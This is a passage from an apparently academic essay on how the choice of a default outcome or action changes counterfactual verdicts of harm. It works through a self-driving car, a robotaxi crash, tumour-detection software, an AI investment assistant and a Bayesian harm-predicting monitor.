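If d succeeds 80% of the time and d₀ succeeds 50% of the time, the range is 0 to 0.2, the same as trial data gave for treatments 1 and 2. If d₀ instead succeeds 95% of the time, the range is 0.15 to 0.2. The choice of default can therefore determine whether observers can rule out that the system assigns d an expected harm of zero. Bellot and colleagues offer no rule for choosing d₀.

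Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train policies to avoid harm over a series of decisions. They compare an action a with a reference action a′, and define the harm rate as the probability that a person in a given state does worse under a than under a′. The agent maximises:

outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate counts small and large losses equally, although another version measures the size of the loss. Counting people produced circular rankings in Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example. That cannot happen here as long as the reference stays fixed, because each action in a given state gets a single score.

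Estimating the harm rate requires two main assumptions. The recorded state must include everything that influences both the choice of action and what follows. The researcher must also specify how a person's outcomes under the two actions are related, since nobody observes both. In the simplest version, the two outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If the average outcome is 6 under a and 5 under a′, each with a standard deviation of 1, the harm rate is 24% when ρ is 0, 16% when ρ is 0.5 and about 1% when ρ is 0.9. Because data cannot determine ρ, Li and colleagues recommend trying several values.

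Under further conditions, the learned policy's harm provably approaches that of the best policy for the chosen β and reference action as the amount of data grows and the estimates improve. This guarantee does not cover harm measured against a different reference action.

In their introductory example, the choice of reference changes which treatment plan appears safer. Four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. With medication as the reference, operating on everyone both times gives a total outcome of 30 and an average harm rate of 1/2. Operating only the first time gives 29 and a harm rate of 1/4, so it appears safer. With surgery as the reference, always operating would have a harm rate of 0. Switching to medication the second time lowers the total outcome, so it would harm at least one patient and have an average harm rate of at least 1/8.

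Li and colleagues also applied their method to HIV treatment, using records of 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months. They grouped the treatments into four options and took one as the reference. The table shows their results for ρ = 0.5.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.06 | 0.27 |
| Penalises harm, β = 3 | 5.32 | 0.13 |
| Penalises harm, β = 7 | 4.90 | 0.07 |
| Treatment as recorded | 3.35 | 0.38 |
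| Random choice | 3.36 | 0.34 |

With β at 7, the penalty removes about three quarters of the harm and reduces the outcome by about a fifth. Recorded treatment did no better than random choice, which is a reason to be cautious about trusting an earlier policy.

Li and colleagues report results for three values of β and three of ρ, but only one reference action. The harm rate of the policy that ignores harm is the same for every ρ, although it should vary under their formula. This suggests they used a single value of ρ to score all the policies. If so, the results don't show how sensitive the harm estimates are to the choice of ρ.

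### Who chooses the default

A developer whose system always recommends treatment 2 has an incentive to make treatment 2 the default, because the reported harm is then 0. The designer's interests can also affect how an evaluation measures value. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe from the designer's perspective, so a disaster for other people counts only as far as the designer cares about it.

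Drug trials provide evidence that the choice of comparison can favour whoever pays for a study. In 2006 the psychiatrist Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the manufacturer-sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug, so trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions. The reviewers identified the dose of the competing drug as one possible source of bias.

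Developers could disclose their defaults, get outside approval for them or commit to them before testing. Neither the research on side effects nor the two papers on counterfactual harm tests whether these safeguards work, so the evidence here comes from other fields.

Disclosure is most useful if it allows outsiders to repeat the calculation with another default, for which they need the causal model and the outcome data as well as the original default. Merely admitting to a conflict of interest can backfire. In an experiment that Daylian Cain and colleagues published in 2005, advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those who didn't, and their listeners did not discount it enough.

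The reliability of outside approval depends on who selects and pays the approver. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. But the auditors measured pollution against an existing limit, whereas someone approving a default would have to decide what the limit should be.

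Fixing the default in advance prevents a developer from choosing it to suit the test results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 after trials had to register their main outcome in advance. Registration may not explain the whole difference, since other things changed over the same period. The requirement also applied to the outcome measured rather than the comparison. A developer could get around a similar rule for defaults by testing the system privately, then registering a default that suits the results before the official test.

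## How the choice of default changes the verdict on an AI system's action

Fixing a default before testing matters only if another default would have given a different result. Three cases show how large the difference can be, and how easily people can mistake a disagreement about the facts, or about what the system could have done, for one about the default.

### The car that hit the fence

Beckers and colleagues describe Bob, who is riding in a self-driving car on a highway when it detects a stationary car ahead. The manufacturer assumes that drivers need 10 seconds to take control, but the cars will collide in 8. The software therefore steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, and the impact injures him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back, and escaped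 unhurt.

Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. In the manufacturer's model, the software can either hit the fence or do nothing. Hitting the fence preempts the worse crash. Bob's car did not hit the stationary car, so we can hold that fixed and suppose that it didn't hit the fence either. Bob would then be unhurt, so the contrasting outcome has a utility of 1. Under the default-utility definition, the harm is d − 0.5 if the default utility d is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

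The default-action definition needs no contingency. If the default is to do nothing, the harm is 0 and the benefit is 0.5, because Bob would have been worse off had the software done nothing. If the default is to alert him, the harm depends on the probability q that he would have escaped unhurt after an alert. If he would otherwise have hit the stationary car, the expected harm of hitting the fence is 0.5q and the expected benefit is 0.5(1 − q).

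| Default | Harm of hitting the fence |
|---|---|
| Utility d = 0.5 | 0 |
| Utility d = 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Utility d = 1 | 0.5 |
| Action: do nothing | 0 |
| Action: alert Bob | 0.5q |

The last row of the table changes the available options as well as the default. Alerting Bob can be the default only if it is one of the options, and the manufacturer's model leaves it out. Beckers and colleagues trace the dispute to this difference in options. They set d at 1 throughout, so the car harms Bob by 0.5 in either model. In the manufacturer's model, the harm is not strict, because doing nothing would have been worse. If the model includes alerting Bob and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. If nobody knows whether he is right, the expected strict harm with d at 1 is 0.5q, the same as in the last row.

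Bob and the manufacturer may therefore disagree about three things. The first is the default, for example whether a minor injury is an acceptable result in an emergency. The second is the value of q, a factual matter that researchers could test by giving drivers in a simulator 8 seconds' warning and counting how many escape. The third is whether the model should include the option of alerting Bob, which depends on whose conduct is being judged. The software had only two options because the manufacturer gave it only two. A model limited to those options is reasonable for judging the software's choice but poor for judging the manufacturer's design.

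The default can also affect how a designer programs the car. Suppose the car maximises expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ is its harm aversion. Hitting the fence has an expected utility of 0.5, and alerting Bob has an expected utility of q. If the default is to do nothing, neither action does any harm, so the car hits the fence whenever q is below 0.5. If the default is to alert Bob, hitting the fence scores 0.5 − 0.5λq, and the car chooses it only when q is below 1/(2 + λ). Under this default, if q is 0.2, a car with λ above 3 would hand control to a driver who has an 80% chance of a severe crash.

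Minimising harm under the default-utility definition has a different drawback. In the two-option model with d at 1, hitting the fence and doing nothing each do a harm of 0.5. The figure for doing nothing is 0.5 because the best available contrast with the severe crash is hitting the fence, which gives min(1, 0.5) − 0 = 0.5. Minimising harm would therefore give the car no reason to choose a minor injury over a severe one. For any d between 0 and 1, hitting the fence does less harm, and the strict variant also favours it when d is 1.

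### A crash in Santa Monica

A real crash in January 2026 raised a similar question. A driverless taxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that police mentioned no injuries, but that the company later told the federal road safety regulator about minor ones.

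If the default is an attentive human driver, the taxi did no harm and spared the child a harder impact. If the default utility is that of an uninjured child, the taxi did harm, provided the model includes some way of avoiding the collision, such as driving more slowly. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so if the taxi braked steadily, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it short of the child from any speed below about 16 mph. An evaluator who thinks a careful driver would have passed a school at 15 mph would therefore conclude that the taxi harmed the child.

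Both comparisons can be correct. The company's comparison measures how well the taxi reacted once the child appeared, while the comparison with a slower car also covers how the taxi was driving beforehand. An evaluator who considers only what happened after the emergency began cannot fault the system for anything it did to cause it.

The company could also point to its average record. Over roughly 50 million miles, its cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At those rates, its cars had about 64 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 203. This record is a strong argument for allowing the cars on the road, but it doesn't show whether a human driver would have avoided any particular one of the 64 crashes.

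### The missed tumour

Beckers and colleagues also describe software that examines brain scans for tumours and decides whether to recommend surgery. It is more accurate than doctors overall but sometimes misses a tumour that surgeons could have removed. One patient dies after the software misses her tumour. Her family and the hospital agree that she would probably have lived if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy, so it is only fair to compare her death with what could have happened under that policy.

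Suppose that the software finds 90% of operable tumours and doctors find 80%. Patients live if their tumour is found, with a utility of 1, and die if it is missed, with a utility of 0. The software misses one patient's tumour, which a doctor would have had an 80% chance of finding. If the default action is a doctor's reading, the harm is 0.8. If the default is the software's reading, the harm is 0, because comparing any action with itself gives a harm of 0.

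Beckers and colleagues suggest modelling this dispute as a disagreement about the default utility, d, but the hospital's position is hard to express that way. The patient would have lived if the software had reported the tumour, so the harm of its report is d. The hospital could argue that patients are entitled only to the average result under its policy, which is 0.9, but this only lowers the harm from 1 to 0.9 because the patient's utility was 0. To get a harm of 0, the hospital would have to set d at the utility of death. It could justify this only by arguing that death is what its policy produces for a patient with this scan, which amounts to using the policy as a default action.

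The family and the hospital may also be judging different events. If the event is the software's report, the obvious alternative is a correct report, and it doesn't matter how good doctors are. If the event is the hospital's decision to use the software, the alternative is a doctor's reading, and the harm depends on whether the doctor would have found the tumour. A lawyer who moves from one event to the other changes the event being judged as well as the default.

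The hospital has a stronger case when it defends its decision to adopt the software. Of every 1,000 patients with operable tumours, the software misses 100 and doctors would miss 200. These figures don't determine how many of the 100 a doctor would have saved, and the range that Bellot and colleagues derive for expected harm allows any number from 0 to 100. If the software and the doctors make their mistakes independently, the number is 100 × 0.8 = 80. Compared with doctors, the software then harms 80 patients and benefits 180.

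The harm rate that Li and colleagues use would count those 80 patients, even though the software is better on average. Under Sarvet and Stensrud's interventionist definition, the software does no harm as long as nothing known about the patient in advance suggests that a doctor would do better. The hospital can accept both results, because its decision was good for its patients as a group and probably also caused this patient's death.

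If the hospital gives harm extra weight, its decision to adopt the software may also depend on the default. With doctors as the default, the software scores 0.9 − 0.08λ and doctors score 0.8, so the hospital should adopt the software only if λ is below 1.25. With the software as the default, doctors score 0.8 − 0.18λ and the software scores 0.9, so the hospital should use the software whatever λ is. A hospital with λ at 2 would refuse to introduce the software, but would keep using it if the hospital already regarded the software as standard care.

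The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the rate of cancers appearing between screenings was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each woman had only one kind of screening, so the trial doesn't show how many of the women whose cancers AI-supported screening missed would have been diagnosed earlier under the usual method.

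The effect of choosing a doctor as the default is easier to test in diagnosis than in treatment, because a doctor and a computer can read the same scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also covers the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which used paired readings and found that replacing one of two radiologists with AI detected at least about as many cancers. In the brain tumour dispute, the hospital could mix the patient's scan with others and give them to doctors who don't know what happened to her. The share who find the tumour would be a direct estimate of the harm when a doctor's reading is the default.

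Using both readings could also avoid the dispute. If a doctor and the software both read every scan, and surgeons operate when either finds a tumour, the two together miss only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of tumours, again assuming independent mistakes. Nobody with a tumour is worse off than under either default. However, reading the scans takes more time, and there may be more false alarms, some of which could lead to needless brain surgery.

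### The investment assistant

In the previous two cases, changing the default tended to bring in a new option or a different event. An example from Richens and colleagues allows a cleaner test. Alice has invested $80 in the stock market. Her return is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, and it finds three things it could do besides leaving the investment alone:

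- Multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, which multiplies the return by K.
- Make a clever trade that adds $10 to the return whatever the market does.
- Cancel the investment and give Alice back her $80.

An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. An assistant that also penalises variance never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty. It changes the size of the investment or cancels it, because its objective treats losses that the market would have caused anyway the same as losses that the assistant causes. Richens and colleagues present harm aversion as the remedy, with the untouched investment as the default.

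They derive a formula for the expected harm when returns are normally distributed and the same market movements would have occurred under the default. Let ΔU be the expected return of the action minus that of the default, let Δσ be the difference between their standard deviations, and let z = ΔU/|Δσ|. Their formula is equivalent to:

expected harm = |Δσ| × φ(z) − ΔU × Φ(−z)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −z. If the standard deviations are equal, the harm is the shortfall in expected return, or 0 if there is none.

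For example, compared with leaving the investment alone, cancelling it lowers the expected return by $20 and the standard deviation by $100, so z = −0.2 and the harm is 100 × 0.391 + 20 × 0.579 = 50.7. The table gives the harm of each action under two defaults, followed by its score when λ is 15.

| Action | Harm, default untouched | Score | Harm, default cash | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | 100 | 30.7 | −360 |
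| Make the trade | 0 | **110** | 26.7 | −290 |
| Cancel | 50.7 | −680 | 0 | **80** |
| Multiply by 20 | 158.3 | −374 | 179.7 | −696 |

The assistant makes the trade if the default is the untouched investment, but cancels the investment if the default is $80 in cash. No other value of K scores higher than 100 under the first default, or as high as −300 under the second.

The theorem that benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility provides a check on the harm of cancelling, which is 50.7. The benefit of cancelling, compared with leaving the investment alone, is 30.7, the same as the harm of leaving it alone compared with cash. Benefit minus harm is therefore 30.7 − 50.7 = −20, which matches the difference in expected return. The appendix to Richens and colleagues' paper has a sign error that makes the harm of cancelling 30.7 instead of 50.7. The assistant would prefer the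 trade with either figure.

Nothing but the default has changed between the two sets of results. Alice's options, the market and λ are all the same. The default does not always matter, however:

| Harm aversion | Default untouched | Default cash |
|---|---|---|
| λ below 10.7 | Multiply by 20 | Multiply by 20 |
| λ from 10.7 to 11.9 | Multiply by 20 | Cancel |
| λ above 11.9 | Make the trade | Cancel |

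The cash default also removes the distinction that harm aversion was supposed to capture. Cash is worth $80 whatever the market does, so the harm of any action is the amount by which Alice ends up below $80. Calculating it doesn't require knowing what would have happened otherwise. The assistant counts every loss against itself, including losses from Alice's own decision to invest, so it behaves much like the assistant that penalises variance.

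This is a good reason to prefer the untouched investment as the default when Alice chose to invest and the assistant only manages her money. If the assistant had put her savings into the market without asking, cash would be the better default, because she would not have taken the risk herself.

In an intermediate case, Alice might have told the assistant to invest part of her money and it invested everything. Suppose the default is to leave a share s of the $80 invested and keep the rest in cash. With λ at 15, the assistant cancels the investment if s is below about 30% and makes the trade if s is higher. Whether s should be 50% or 100% makes no practical difference, because the assistant makes the trade in either case.

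### Verdicts over a range of defaults

To handle disagreement about the default, an evaluator can first fix the event, the options and the probabilities, since a dispute about any of these needs separate treatment. She can then calculate the verdict for each default that someone has a reason to defend, and report where it changes. A verdict is robust if it stays the same for all of these defaults.

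This is easy to do for a default utility d, because the harm never falls as d rises. If a better contrasting outcome is available, the event is harmful exactly when d is above the person's actual utility. Above that point, the amount of harm rises with d until d reaches the utility of the best contrasting outcome, and then stays constant. To decide whether there was harm in the fence case, the parties therefore need to settle only whether the utility of an injury like Bob's is below the default.

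Default actions have no natural order, so the evaluator has to list them. She has to leave out the action under examination, because no action harms anyone compared with itself, so a verdict of harm could not hold for every default on a list that included it. Comparisons between actions can still be robust. If one action leaves the person at least as well off as another in every context, it has at least as high an expected utility and does no more harm, whatever the default action is, so it scores at least as high for every λ of 0 or more.

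| Verdict | Defaults for which it holds |
|---|---|
| The car harmed Bob | Any d above 0.5; alerting Bob, if he would have escaped |
| Hitting the fence was better than doing nothing | Every default action |
| The software's report harmed the patient | Any d above 0 |
| Using the software harmed the patient | A doctor's reading, if the doctor would have found the tumour |
| The assistant should trade rather than leave the investment alone | Every default action |
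| The assistant should trade rather than cancel, with λ at 15 | At least about 30% of the money stays invested |

A verdict can be robust to the choice of default and still conflict with what people want. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, a manufacturer must decide whether its driverless cars should travel at the speed limit or at 80% of it. The chance of a fatal accident is 1 in a million per trip at the limit and half that at the lower speed. A quick trip has a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9 and death −1,000,000. With the default d at 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 for driving at the limit and 0.1 for driving slowly. With d at 0.9, the figures are about 0.5 and 0. No default above the utility of death makes driving at the limit less harmful, yet in the example most people prefer cars that drive at the limit, even after learning the risks.

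*Quantifying Harm* explains this preference by supposing that people treat such small probabilities as 0. Driving at the limit then causes no harm, while driving slowly causes a harm of 0.1 if d is 1 and none if d is 0.9. The default matters again, but only because the probabilities have changed. A report that a verdict is robust should therefore include the probabilities and the value of λ used to reach it.

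### What a court or regulator still has to decide

Comparing several defaults can show the parties what they are arguing about. If Bob and the manufacturer both accept that he was entitled to arrive unhurt, they have settled the default and still need evidence about q and a ruling on whether the case concerns the software's choice or the manufacturer's design. In the tumour case, tests with other doctors can show how likely a doctor was to find the tumour, but no test can show whether the patient had a right to a doctor's reading.

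A court cannot award a range of damages, so it has to choose a default when the verdict or the amount depends on one. Existing law often guides the choice. Negligence law supplies a default action, and product liability law in the European Union supplies an entitlement. Even when the verdict doesn't depend on the default, the amount of harm can. The software's report harms the patient for every d above 0, but the amount of harm is d.

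A finding of harm also does not establish that anyone is liable. If d = 1, the car harmed Bob even if hitting the fence was the best thing it could have done. Whether the manufacturer should compensate him for a justified injury depends on how the cost of accidents should be shared, which the choice of default does not determine.

Regulators have more freedom than courts because they can ask for several comparisons before deciding. After the crash in Santa Monica, Waymo published a comparison with an attentive human driver in the same situation. Investigators could also ask what would have happened if the taxi had approached at 15 mph, and how fast careful drivers usually pass that school. If those drivers slow down to 15 mph, Waymo's comparison leaves out the most important thing they do differently.

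## Whether an evaluator can set defaults without a full specification of values

Someone investigating a single crash can choose comparisons that suit the case, but software that checks every action of another AI system needs its defaults in advance. Nobody has written down everything that makes an outcome good, so it would help if an evaluator that only flags harm could work from a much less complete specification. A building inspector can reject dangerous wiring without knowing what kind of house the owner wants. Whether an evaluator can judge harm in a similar way depends on its required output: a yes-or-no verdict, an amount of harm or a choice between actions.

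### What each definition takes as input

All the definitions need a causal model, which is mostly a matter of fact. They differ in the values they need.

To reach a yes-or-no verdict under the default-utility definition, the evaluator has to know whether the actual outcome is below the default utility d and which other outcomes are better than it. When the self-driving car steered Bob into the fence, she has to judge only that his injury was worse than being unhurt and that it fell below an acceptable level, without saying how much worse it was.

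Measuring how much harm was done requires numerical utilities, but not a complete utility function. The formula measures how far the utility of the actual outcome falls below the default utility d or the utility of the contrasting outcome, whichever is lower. Replacing every utility above d with d therefore doesn't change any amount of harm. For example, if the customary tip is 20%, and $25 and $50 both exceed that, an evaluator can measure the harm of a $5 tip without knowing how much more the waiter would enjoy $50 than $25. This is the best argument for hoping that flagging harm is easier than describing what is good.

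The default-action definition has no such cut-off. It counts the theft of half a lottery jackpot as a loss even though the winner is still rich, so it requires a utility for every outcome that the actual or default action could lead to.

| Task | Values the evaluator has to supply |
|---|---|
| Default utility: was there harm? | Whether the outcome is below d; which outcomes are better than it |
| Default utility: how much harm? | d; the utilities of outcomes below d |
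| Default action: was there harm? | ā; whether its result would have been better; which causal paths count |
| Default action: how much harm? | The same, with utilities for all the outcomes of both actions |
| Adding a normality ranking | Which alternatives are at least as normal as what happened |
| Weighing harm against benefit | Utilities for all outcomes; the harm aversion λ |

An evaluator can state a single value of d or a single action ā briefly, but both can vary with the context. A model with ten yes-or-no background variables has 1,024 contexts, so in practice an evaluator would use a rule, such as "customers tip 20%" or "doctors follow the guidelines". Rules covering every situation a general-purpose system might meet would have to settle who owes what to whom, which is a large part of a moral theory. If ā also had to be good conduct in every context, a designer who could write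 it down could simply have the system follow it.

An evaluator has to specify even more to measure harm to a population. *Quantifying Harm* proposes adding up the harm to each person, plus a penalty, α, for disproportionate harm, which applies if any protected group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than a margin, β. The evaluator has to supply a default for each person, list the protected groups in advance, and choose α and β. The paper leaves the question of what should determine the defaults to future empirical and philosophical work.

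### How errors spread

An evaluator might manage with approximate defaults if small errors in them changed the amount of harm only slightly. A default utility d meets this condition. If d is wrong by at most ε, the lower of d and the contrasting outcome's utility is also wrong by at most ε, and so is the harm. Taking the largest value over several alternatives, or averaging over contexts, does not increase the error. Suppose Alice has $30, leaves a $5 tip, and the custom turns out to be 18% instead of 20%. The harm falls from 0.15 to 0.13. If she has only $5, the error makes no difference, because she could not have reached either default.

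The error in harm can be larger in other cases. If each utility is wrong by up to ε, the harm can be wrong by up to 2ε, because the utilities of the actual and contrasting outcomes may be wrong in opposite directions. Over n people, an error of ε in each person's default can add up to nε. If the evaluator subtracts λ times the harm from expected utility, she also multiplies the error by λ. With λ at 100, the value Richens and colleagues used in their dose study, an error of 0.01 in d can shift an action's score by 1, the full range of the utility scale.

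A small error can also reverse a choice. In the earlier example, the patient can stay on medication, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that either cures or kills him. Suppose the risk of death is 1%.

| Default d | Harm of medication | Harm of surgery | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.005 | Medication |
| 0.51 | 0.0099 | 0.005 | Surgery |

The wrong choice increases harm by only about 0.005. In general, raising d by ε raises the harm of any action by between 0 and ε, so the difference between two actions' harms changes by at most ε. An evaluator who minimises harm with a slightly wrong default therefore never does much more harm than necessary. But the patient may care about more than harm. His expected utility is 0.99 with surgery and 0.5 with medication, so an error of 0.01 in the default can lower his expected utility by 0.49.

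Errors in a default action are harder to control, because a default with the right average result can still be the wrong default. Treatments 1 and 2 both save 80% of patients, but giving no treatment causes a harm of 0.3 compared with treatment 1 and 0.4 compared with treatment 2. If the evaluator knows only that 80% of patients survive under the default and 50% survive without treatment, the harm could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, according to the range that Bellot and colleagues derive.

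The effect of switching defaults depends on how much their results differ in the same context. If their utilities differ by an average of δ in absolute value, harms measured against them differ by at most δ. Treatments 1 and 2 lead to different outcomes for 32% of patients, since 16% would survive only with treatment 1 and 16% only with treatment 2. The bound is therefore 0.32, although the harm of each of the three options changes by at most 0.16. No trial could measure the 32%, because no patient takes both treatments, so an evaluator can know exactly how well her default works on average without knowing how far her harm figures are off.

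### The healthy passer-by

*Quantifying Harm* considers a hospital that could save five patients by using the organs of Billy, a healthy passer-by. The paper takes everyone's present health as the default. But its verdict that sparing Billy harms nobody requires the patients' default to be the utility of death, because they will die without his organs. The default is therefore not just a neutral fact that a doctor could measure, though it looks like one.

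Suppose instead that the hospital already has suitable organs from a dead donor who had consented, but throws them away. The patients are as ill as before, and they die. If their default is still the utility of death, the hospital did not harm them, which is very hard to accept. The default has to be higher here, and the only relevant difference is that the patients have some claim to donated organs and none to Billy's. So the default that protects Billy already depends on the view that his organs belong to him.

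Using a default action does not avoid the problem. Suppose the default action ā is to leave Billy alone. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, killing him does a harm of 1 and a benefit of 5. A rule that weighs harm against benefit rejects the killing only if the harm aversion λ is above 4, so an evaluator with the right default and a moderate harm aversion would still kill him.

The paper also suggests treating Billy as a protected group of one. If the patients' default is their present health of 0.3, sparing Billy does more total harm than killing him, 1.5 compared with 1. But killing him puts all the harm on Billy, who then suffers 0.83 more than the average over all six people. If he is spared, each patient suffers only 0.05 more than the average. With β at 0.5, only killing him incurs the penalty, and any α above 0.5 makes killing Billy worse than sparing him. If the patients'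 default were full health, sparing him would do 5 in harm, so α would have to exceed 4. The evaluator still has to supply a moral view, but now does so through the penalty instead of the default.

### Shorter specifications

An evaluator can rely on a less complete specification of values by protecting a short list of interests. Richens and colleagues discuss an account by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman on which people harm someone if they cause pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. An evaluator with such a list needs no utility scale as long as some available action causes none of these.

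A list of harms to avoid cannot settle the default when every available action causes something on it. The self-driving car could hit the fence or the stationary car, and both would injure Bob, so the list alone gives no reason to prefer the fence. The six items can combine in 64 ways, even ignoring severity, and an evaluator needs a ranking to choose among them. The list also omits many cases, such as stealing half of someone's lottery win, which causes none of the six, or paying a slightly low wage, which usually causes none either. A list is therefore more useful for preventing a few grave harms than for settling the ordinary cases in which people disagree about defaults.

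An evaluator can instead borrow defaults from law or professional standards. She then doesn't have to write the norms herself, but they involve just as many values, because legislators and professional bodies have already put them in. Borrowing is sensible where the rules are clear, but it fails where the law permits two actions and requires neither, as with euthanasia in the Netherlands. A system that works across borders also needs a way to determine whose law applies. Laws and guidelines rarely specify utilities, so the evaluator still has to measure the harm of breaking them.

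A more ambitious idea is to derive defaults from boundaries between agents, a concept that the AI researcher Andrew Critch has tried to make precise. The basic rule is that people leave one another's bodies and affairs alone unless they have agreed otherwise. Agreements add duties, so a doctor owes a patient treatment but a passing farmer does not. Applying this rule doesn't require a view about how good anyone's life is, and it gives the expected verdicts in many of the standard cases: Batman may keep his golf clubs, the robber may not attack Robin, and the hospital may not touch Billy.

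It does need a view about where the boundaries lie. Supporters hope to define them mathematically using a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings. Anyone who knows the values of these variables learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. A Markov blanket could show where influence enters a person's life, but not which influences are acceptable. Smoke from a factory and a competitor's lower prices both reach a shopkeeper from outside, but most people think only the smoke might violate a boundary.

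Consent raises similar questions. Pulling an unconscious swimmer out of a river crosses a boundary without agreement. One could say that people agree to duties to rescue strangers by living in a country whose laws impose them, but then "agreement" covers almost anything a legislature decides. The proposal summarizes many people's views about interference well, but it needs fewer values than a full moral theory only if people already agree about property, consent and pollution.

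### Learning defaults from people

If people cannot write down their defaults, software might infer them from what people choose. *Quantifying Harm* cites an experiment by Rigoli and colleagues, who offered people gambles with identical probabilities and payoffs but described some as belonging to a low-value context and others to a high-value one. The participants chose differently in the two contexts, although they knew the label did not affect the odds. The paper suggests that they used a lower default in the low-value context.

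Rigoli and colleagues explain the same choices by a change in the utility function. Their experiment does not distinguish the two explanations, and *Quantifying Harm* calls for new experiments that could. Until someone can tell them apart, software that learns from people's choices may predict those choices well without identifying their defaults. Even if it does identify them, the defaults will reflect what people treat as acceptable and have the same drawbacks as any default based on what usually happens.

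A designer could avoid stating a default by training a system on human feedback that penalises harmful actions. Richens and colleagues prove a theorem that limits this approach. It concerns objectives that average a score over outcomes, where the score can also depend on the action and the circumstances in which the agent acts. Expected utility, cost functions and most learned rewards have this form.

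They count an action as needlessly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm compared with ā. The theorem states that for every such objective, there is some change in how outcomes depend on actions after which an agent that maximises the objective may be needlessly harmful. This is true even if the agent trains again after the change. The theorem has two main assumptions:

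- One agent takes a single action, and no hidden factor influences both the action and its outcome.
- For ā and at least two other actions, the best outcome of each has a higher utility than the worst outcome of any other. In other words, the choice of action never settles by itself who is better off.

The two treatments show why the theorem holds. Compared with no treatment, only treatment 2 does harm. In a second, hypothetical world, only treatment 1 does harm, but each treatment still saves 80%. Trials would give the same results in both worlds, so any score based only on treatments and outcomes has the same averages in both. An objective that ranks treatment 1 higher is needlessly harmful in the second world, and one that ranks treatment 2 higher is needlessly harmful in the first. If it ranks them equally, the agent may choose the more harmful one. Subtracting λ times the harm avoids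 this for any positive λ, because the harm is 0 for one treatment and 0.1 for the other. However, calculating the harm requires knowing which world is actual.

The theorem as stated does not account for an agent that is rewarded only for taking the default action. Such an agent always takes the default, which does no harm compared with itself, so the agent is never needlessly harmful. The proof excludes this case by limiting the agent to options other than the pure default. However, an agent that never departs from the default is of little use, and in the example the problem arises for any objective that favours treating patients at all.

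The theorem therefore gives a good reason not to leave a default implicit in a learned reward. The evaluator needs an explicit causal model and an explicit default so that she can recalculate the harm when conditions change. But the theorem holds for every default ā, so it doesn't help her choose one.

### Predicting the probability of harm

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several groups of co-authors have proposed a separate system that predicts whether an action will cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. In the version described in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the predictor assigns a probability to each of many theories of how the world works and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues treat harm as any event, H, that either happens or doesn't, and they deliberately do not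 choose between the default-utility and default-action definitions.

The predictor relies on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the penalty for group harm.) It then takes the highest probability of H under any of the theories it kept. If α is less than δ times the probability that the predictor initially gave the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of H never exceeds this figure.

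Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where an agent repeatedly chose among ten options and an explosion ended the run if the reward was too high. When α was close to 0, the predictor blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked very little and the agent often died. Defining harm was easy here because the researchers could write it as a reward above a fixed number.

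Outside a simulation, someone has to specify H. The 2024 paper requires a source of data about harm but leaves building one to future work. It also suggests that people could describe harm in ordinary language while the predictor stays uncertain about what they meant. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops this idea. Its predictor considers a range of plausible interpretations of a safety rule or moral instruction, and if some of them imply harm, it can identify the safest option.

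Unlike uncertainty about facts, uncertainty about interpretation may not be reduced by more data. Suppose two theories have the same equations but different defaults, so that withholding a tip is harmful under one and not under the other. Both give the same probability to everything anyone could observe about waiters and tips, so these observations cannot change how likely the predictor considers one theory relative to the other. If the data also include people's judgements of harm, the predictor can learn defaults from them, but they will be the defaults of the people who made the judgements.

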